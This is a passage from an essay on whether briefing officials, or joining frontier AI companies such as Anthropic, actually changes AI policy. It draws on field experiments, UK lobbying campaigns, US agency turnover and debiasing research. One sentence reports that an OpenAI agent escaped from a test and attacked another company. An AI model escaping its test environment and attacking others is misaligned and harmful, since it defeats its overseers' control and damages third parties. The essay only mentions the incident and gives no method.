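*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities at its training convention for 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities. The researchers randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38% of those invited came, and a local instructor explained that several good studies had found that such letters get more people to pay.

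Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors the researchers had invited phoned the municipalities. Of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on collecting taxes than those who stayed away. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who didn't come. An effect of 10 points on those who attended is equivalent to about 4 points across all the invited mayors. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect on those who attended could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points.

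An adviser who briefed 100 mayors and later found 42 of them sending reminders might feel responsible for all 42, but by the 32% baseline, about 32 would have sent them anyway. Advisers usually can't tell, because they have no group of similar officials they didn't brief.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 764 local officials how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's finding. They didn't favour good news or results that confirmed what they already believed. But 28% gave the same estimate as before, though some of them may have made changes too small for the survey to register.

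Evidence can persuade officials, and those who hear it sometimes act on it. But Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy and hardly controversial, and presented it at an event run by an organisation the mayors trusted. They also couldn't rule out that a simple recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked just as well.

### Do governments act on their own tests?

US cities often fail to adopt ideas they have tested themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019. Behavioural scientists had helped city departments improve letters and emails, for instance to get more people to pay fines. City staff helped design the new versions, lawyers approved them, and the scientists presented the results to city leaders. By 2021 or soon after, the cities had adopted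 only 27% of the tested ideas.

DellaVigna and colleagues had also asked 118 researchers and practitioners to predict which ideas the cities would adopt.

| Type of trial | Experts' prediction | Ideas adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Found no benefit, or harm | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Found a benefit that could be due to chance | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Found a clear benefit | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| Tested a new letter or email | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
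| Changed an existing letter or email | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The experts expected good results to make cities much more likely to adopt an idea, but cities were almost as likely to adopt ideas that had failed as ones that had worked. There were too few trials to rule out a moderate effect of the evidence, but the gap between new and existing letters is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers' main explanation is inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to change the wording. A new letter needs staff, a process and somebody to decide to send it again. The gap between existing and new letters also appeared within the same city, and for emails that cost almost nothing to send. Which letters already existed wasn't random, so something else could explain part of the difference.

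DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city employees what would help them adopt successful ideas. Employees said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Cities were more likely to adopt an idea if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there (33% against 19%), though this difference could be due to chance.

### Why AI policy is harder

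Both of CeSIA's clearest successes were changes to documents that officials were already writing, as the American results would lead us to expect. Advisers therefore have good reason to look for drafts in progress. But many of the top priorities of people worried about catastrophe, such as a licensing agency or a power to stop a dangerous release, would be new, and would need money, staff and a political decision even if nobody opposed them.

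Proposals to regulate AI do face opposition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* uses British government disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 to count ministerial meetings. It found at least 530 with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, so this doesn't prove that the companies got what they wanted. But no industry had lobbied the Brazilian mayors against reminder letters.

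The evidence is also weaker, because no comparable set of trials shows that a licensing agency can prevent a catastrophe. On the other hand, a minister who believes that AI threatens national security has a much stronger reason to act than a mayor has to send letters, so a good briefing could occasionally have a larger effect than any found in these studies.

The American results support Charbel-Raphael's view that people worried about AI put too much of their effort into research and too little into getting a few leaders to act. They don't show how many leaders will act, and the 10-point effect in Brazil is probably too high an estimate for any AI policy that would cost companies a lot of money.

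### Two cases in Washington

Charbel-Raphael concedes that access to the executive depends on who is in office and probably ends on election day. Some access in Washington ended in 2026 without an election.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government. Few jobs were better for influencing AI policy from the inside. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan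 to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). During those months, officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing is a minor news tracker, so its report needs more caution than the others. But the centre had support in Congress. That June, Senator Ted Budd defended the value of its research in a letter he copied to the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

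If the press accounts are right, Burns lost the post because of experience that would normally count as career capital. Nobody can say what he would have achieved with more time. Without him, the administration still issued an order in June on overseeing the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, so government policy didn't simply become more relaxed. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with serious risks to national security.

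In the other case, an official's concern did have an effect. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about what Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking software, could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. She had not usually been involved in AI policy.

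This fits the claim that a handful of people make the decisions. But Bessent was already in the cabinet, banks were his responsibility, and Mythos gave him a concrete danger to point to. Charbel-Raphael himself thinks Mythos did more to alert people than any open letter. Some adviser may have spent months preparing Treasury officials for such a moment, but if so, the public will probably never hear of it.

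Axios also shows how quickly a trusted contact can leave. David Sacks, one of the White House's main AI advisers, had left earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to go. But Ryan Baasch, an official who had worked with them, was reportedly continuing their approach. An adviser can therefore still have influence after leaving if a colleague who shares their views stays.

### ControlAI's briefings of UK lawmakers

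ControlAI has tried to persuade legislators openly. Its staff have no official role, but they meet lawmakers in person and ask each one to sign a public statement. The statement mentions the risk of extinction from AI, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she began in September 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to lawmakers and the rest to their staff. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and it became easier for lawmakers to add their names because others already had.

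When ControlAI first showed the statement to several MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February, more than 100 lawmakers had signed the statement. Alfour fears that people seeking citations will ask officials what they are ready to say and then recommend that. If García Martínez had done this, she would have taken the word out.

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the work. lgonza reports that almost half of the lawmakers who had not supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign, though lawmakers who agree to meet are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that relies on pressure from constituents rather than direct briefings, took about five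 and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, roughly half as many a year as ControlAI. This comparison comes from people who disclose that they collaborate with ControlAI and who chose which other campaigns to compare it with.

The campaign has led to activity in Parliament, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, with ControlAI's help, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He then proposed a ban on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September, legislators in the UK and the US had introduced bills for such a ban.

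Access to officials has not yet changed the British government's policy on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that ministers were still struggling in October to agree on how far AI rules should go. Burnham did give his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, welcomed this in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), but her account doesn't show that ControlAI caused it.

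Other events were pushing in the same direction. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress, and in July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked another company. ControlAI could separate its own effect from these by copying the Brazilian experiment. It would randomly choose which lawmakers to approach first, then compare what they and the remaining lawmakers say in Parliament over the next year. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because lawmakers who had been briefed would talk to those who hadn't.

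A signature is easier to check than a private memo and survives a change of minister, but not necessarily an election. The Conservative Environment Network, which once had more than 130 MPs, was down to 49 after the 2024 general election. ControlAI's support comes from several parties, which should protect it somewhat better. Public campaigning has other risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears a badly run popular movement would lose sight of existential risk and damage experts' credibility. He also acknowledges that working behind closed doors has left a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

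ControlAI has changed what some legislators are willing to say, and CeSIA has changed what some official documents contain. Neither result is much evidence of whether a government would accept a serious economic cost to make AI safer. The two kinds of work depend on each other. Charbel-Raphael first wrote that the general public has no power, then withdrew the remark because what voters care about affects what policymakers can spend time on. He uses a poll showing nine-to-one French support for AI red lines to reassure advisers that they can safely back such limits. If campaigners make it respectable for ministers to talk about superintelligence, official documents will probably cite CeSIA more often, even if its memos are no more persuasive.

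## How can people check their reasoning before and after joining?

Nobody can compare an insider with a version of the same person who turned the job down, whereas Hjort and colleagues could compare mayors who heard about tax reminders with mayors who didn't. People can still guard against particular mistakes, such as wanting a job for its prestige or misremembering what they expected of it. Psychologists have tested several ways to catch such mistakes, mostly on students and never on people joining AI companies.

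### Before joining

Ivan Vendrov had almost decided to take a two-month contract at OpenAI when he went to lunch at Anthropic's office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join Anthropic.

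The co-founder's contacts were relevant to how much good Anthropic could do, but they were little guide to what a junior recruit would change. To separate the two, Vendrov could have tried a version of Rowe's thought experiment by imagining work with the same effect at a company whose founders knew nobody important. This check is meant to detect the attraction of being near power, but it can fail because people are bad at predicting their own reactions, and because a job that attracts someone for its prestige may still be worth taking.

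People seem to predict others' behaviour better than their own. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students about a coming charity flower sale. Although 83% said they would buy a flower, only 43% did. Their average guess for their fellow students was closer, at 56%. This is a good reason to ask someone with no stake in the job to estimate p_self, the applicant's chance of changing a decision. The applicant could describe the role and the company's record, then ask how often a capable person in that position would succeed. They should keep their own figure to themselves until they have the answer, because hearing it would pull the other person's estimate towards it.

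People with no stake often know little about the company. An applicant can also keep asking people until one gives the answer they want, so applicants should choose whom to ask in advance and write down every reply.

Writing down predictions also guards against misremembering them. Vendrov says he wrote down very little at the time, so his explanation of why he joined depends on memories several years old. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An insider whose company becomes more cautious may similarly wrongly remember having expected to bring about that change.

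The best time for people to write down their reasoning is before they have an offer. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same case materials, but 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew which side they were on before reading, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Someone who researches Anthropic with an offer in hand is like the people who knew their side first, because they already have a stake in the conclusion.

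If people publish their views, others can notice if those views drift, but the timing matters too. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that people think more carefully if they expect, before making up their minds, to justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they don't know. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they did. Applicants should therefore publish a draft of their reasons while they could still say no.

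### Considering the opposite

An applicant can also ask how they would judge the same evidence if it pointed the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students given no special instructions found the study they agreed with more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. Telling students to be as objective as possible made no real difference. But the bias disappeared when students asked themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

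That experiment was about opinions, while a job applicant has something to gain. *Creating Convergence* (1997), by Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff, came closer to the applicant's situation, using the motorcycle case again. Before negotiating, some people had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. With this step, the gap between the two sides' predictions of what a judge would award was about $5,000 instead of about $22,000, and 4% of pairs failed to settle instead of 35%. In related work, Babcock and Loewenstein found that just teaching people about the bias didn't reduce it.

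Listing reasons to decline can backfire if it is too hard. For *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker told people how a nineteenth-century battle had ended and asked them to think of ways it could have gone differently. People who had to find ten ways struggled and saw the real outcome as more inevitable. So an applicant should probably write down the two or three best reasons to decline, and not treat difficulty finding a tenth as evidence that the case for joining is strong.

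Someone considering Anthropic could imagine that the same offer, with the same duties and the same evidence about influence, came from the company they trust least. If they would dismiss the evidence there, they need a specific reason to accept it at Anthropic. The exercise helps less with evidence they never looked for, since the people in these experiments were all shown both sides of the case.

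### Carlsmith's arrangements

Carlsmith settled what he could publish before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he informally tells the communications staff what he is planning. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted. The arrangement protects his general opinions about AI but not his account of what he achieves in his job, which is where outsiders most need independent information.

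He also planned to live so that he would stay financially comfortable if he left, or if Anthropic's shares and the wider AI industry lost value. That makes it easier to resign over a disagreement, but it can't help if he comes to agree with the company.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith put his disagreements with the company on record. He was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thought its typical employee was, and he thought it plausible that he would push harder for regulation. He called its former secret non-disparagement agreements bad. He had heard that its staff were prone to groupthink and overestimated how far the company would put safety before profit, and he said he would judge this once he saw the culture up close. Readers can compare what he says later with this list. But he also said he would feel no duty to speak out whenever he disagreed with something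 Anthropic did, so readers can't tell from his silence whether he has changed his mind.

He sensibly refused to promise that his views wouldn't change, because keeping such a promise would require him to ignore good arguments. But it is hard to tell good arguments from the influence of colleagues. He could also have named the evidence that would make him less worried. If his worry later faded without that evidence, he and his readers would have reason to suspect that his surroundings had influenced him.

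Carlsmith has used his freedom to write. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he says that companies taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to justify their safety at least as thoroughly as nuclear power or commercial aviation does. He thinks it reasonable to make it illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that they meet clear standards. The law now requires far less of his employer. He also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should more or less give up technical safety research to campaign for restraint. That view suits someone in his job, but he already held it when he joined.

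In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), he said he had helped write Claude's constitution, so he did get to do the work he joined for. Both pieces are about AI, not about whether he was right to join. They are some evidence that Anthropic hasn't silenced him and that he hasn't given up his views on restraint, but we can't tell from them what the constitution would have looked like without him.

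### Should safety staff accept shares?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about joining Anthropic asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The commenter argued that someone who helps decide what Claude should be like ought to make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, because employees with shares lose money when the company puts safety before sales, and could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his security, his family and his freedom to choose or fund his own projects later. He decided to accept the shares for now, discuss the decision with colleagues and friends, and perhaps give them up later. He added that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to annoy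 their employer.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares said they had never noticed the share price affecting how they argued internally for commercially costly decisions. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, as Kunda's review of motivated reasoning also found. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. Someone else suggested that an employee with shares may persuade colleagues more easily, because they can say that caution will cost them money too.

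Promising to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. According to one employee, Anthropic matches equity donations three to one for relatively early staff, up to half of their holdings. If an employee pledges shares worth $1 million, the match brings the donation to $4 million. If the share price then halves, the charities lose $2 million, and a generous employee may mind that more than losing their own money.

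Paying safety staff the same total entirely in cash would remove most of the problem. Carlsmith raised this possibility, but noted that paying them less than other staff would make safety work less attractive to researchers who also care about money. Individuals need the company's agreement to get equal cash pay, but they can ask for it, and they can sell their shares once the rules allow. The problem has become more pressing because Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, as Nolan reports, so any shares Carlsmith kept are probably worth far more than when he wrote. The criticism seems strongest for people who decide whether a model is safe to release, and weaker for a junior researcher whose findings others will check.

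### Does it help to disclose a conflict of interest?

Carlsmith told readers about his shares, which is better than hiding them, but disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look suggested a figure.

| How the experimenters paid the advisers | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
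|---|---|---|
| More for accurate guesses | Yes | About $16 |
| More for high guesses | No | About $20 |
| More for high guesses | Yes | About $24 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers whose advisers had the same conflict and didn't disclose it. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure partly because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and partly because they feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

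*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reported later experiments in which people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private. A student whose mentor at OpenAI recommends working there, and mentions owning shares, may find it awkward to bring the shares up again. The student should decide later, away from the mentor.

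Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers were more likely to turn down a conflict if they would have to disclose it. A norm that safety staff publish their financial interests might therefore help mainly by leading some of them to sell those interests.

The coin experiments exaggerate the danger for essays like Carlsmith's, because readers can check an essay's argument, whereas the guessers had no way to check a number. The experiments apply more directly to an insider who discloses owning shares and then asks people to trust that insiders changed the company's position.

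### After joining

Beneath Elmore's post telling insiders to quit, a commenter called Jason proposed precautions for people who join anyway. He had no opinion on whether Elmore was right. But he suspected that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will change their beliefs, and that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them. Taken over a whole group, he pointed out, influence given and influence received must be equal. (A few people can still be far more influential than the rest, but a new recruit among thousands is unlikely to be one of them.) He suggested:

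- planning how to assess, as objectively as possible, whether the company is changing them
- living well below their salary and saving most of the rest
- keeping enough of their social life independent of the company
- publicly setting "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would commit to leave.

Jason was open to the possibility that no such precaution works. Savings are the easiest precaution to verify, because anyone can calculate how many months they could live without a salary. They guard against staying for the money, which 80,000 Hours says makes some people leave later than they think they should. But someone with ten years' savings can still stay because they would miss being important.

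Friends outside the company can notice changes that an insider doesn't. 80,000 Hours advises employees not to talk only to people whose income depends on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. An insider in San Francisco could follow this advice and still find that most of their outside friends work for a competitor or hope to. It helps to talk to at least one person who thinks the insider shouldn't have taken the job.

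Setting conditions for leaving in advance is meant to counter the effectiveness trap, in which people stay because a more important decision is always ahead. *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, provides some evidence for this approach. It compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing product, and setting a minimum target in advance was one that worked. But the same optimism that led students to overestimate how likely they were to buy flowers may lead insiders to overestimate how likely they are to resign. Companies have also revised their safety commitments once these became inconvenient, and a person can revise conditions for leaving without telling anyone. It is safer to give the conditions to a friend who will ask about them on a fixed date.

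It is also hard to find conditions that are both clear and sensible. In an interview, Karnofsky declined to name a level of AI capability at which he would stop if he ran a company. He would want no part in an AI that could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. This approach is reasonable for someone running a company, but an employee who copies it will have a red line for an extreme emergency and none for the ordinary decisions that usually come before one.

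### A prediction log

A log combines several of these checks. For example, a hypothetical researcher plans to join a frontier AI company's safety team in January 2027 and review that choice on 31 December 2028. Before starting, the researcher writes down three company decisions they hope to affect. Two outsiders estimate how likely each one is to go the way the researcher wants if the researcher doesn't join.

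| Decision | Chance with them | Chance without them | Evidence that they changed it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes deception test results with every major release by the end of 2027 | 40% | 30% | A dated plan omits the results, and the next version adopts their proposal | The proposal never reaches anyone who could approve it |
| Outside evaluators test new models before staff use them, by June 2028 | 35% | 30% | The executive who approved it tells a third party that the researcher's memo changed their mind | The company takes away access that evaluators already have |
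| The company delays a release by at least a month after a failed safety test, by the end of 2028 | 25% | 20% | Minutes show that the launch was going ahead until they objected | A model fails the test and the company releases it on schedule |

If any one of the three warning signs appears, the researcher has to discuss it with both outsiders within a month. If the third sign appears, or both of the other two do, the researcher leaves.

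The evidence column is essential because outcomes alone show very little about the researcher's influence. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will go the researcher's way is 61% if the researcher is not involved and 71% if they are. The chance that all three will go the researcher's way only about doubles, from 1.8% to 3.5%.

The researcher also shouldn't commit in advance to leaving if they have changed nothing. Their estimates imply edges of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so even if these are exactly right, there is about an 81% chance that they will change none of the three and have to leave under that rule. To get evidence sooner, they could record every smaller recommendation they make and whether a plan or document changed because of it.

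The log leaves out the harm the researcher may do, so they should also record the share of their time they expect to spend on safety. 80,000 Hours warns employees to watch for changes in their role, and has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work. If the researcher expected to spend 90% of their time on safety and actually spends 50%, the original case for joining no longer applies, whatever happened to the three decisions.

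Confidentiality makes the review harder. If the researcher writes the log before joining, it contains no secrets, so the outsiders can keep a copy. But at the review, the researcher may be able to answer only "yes" or "no" for each line, and could be interpreting the evidence generously. A colleague with access to the documents, preferably from another team, could check the answers.

One researcher who moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, reviewed the move after a year in a short published list of what they had misjudged. They had most underestimated the value of the company's data, such as records of how hundreds of employees use coding agents, and most overestimated how much easier the company would make experiments that were already possible outside. They blamed their relatively low output largely on not finding good enough ideas, and planned to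 stay but work more closely with two former colleagues at Redwood. The review is candid about their research but doesn't mention any company decision that they changed.
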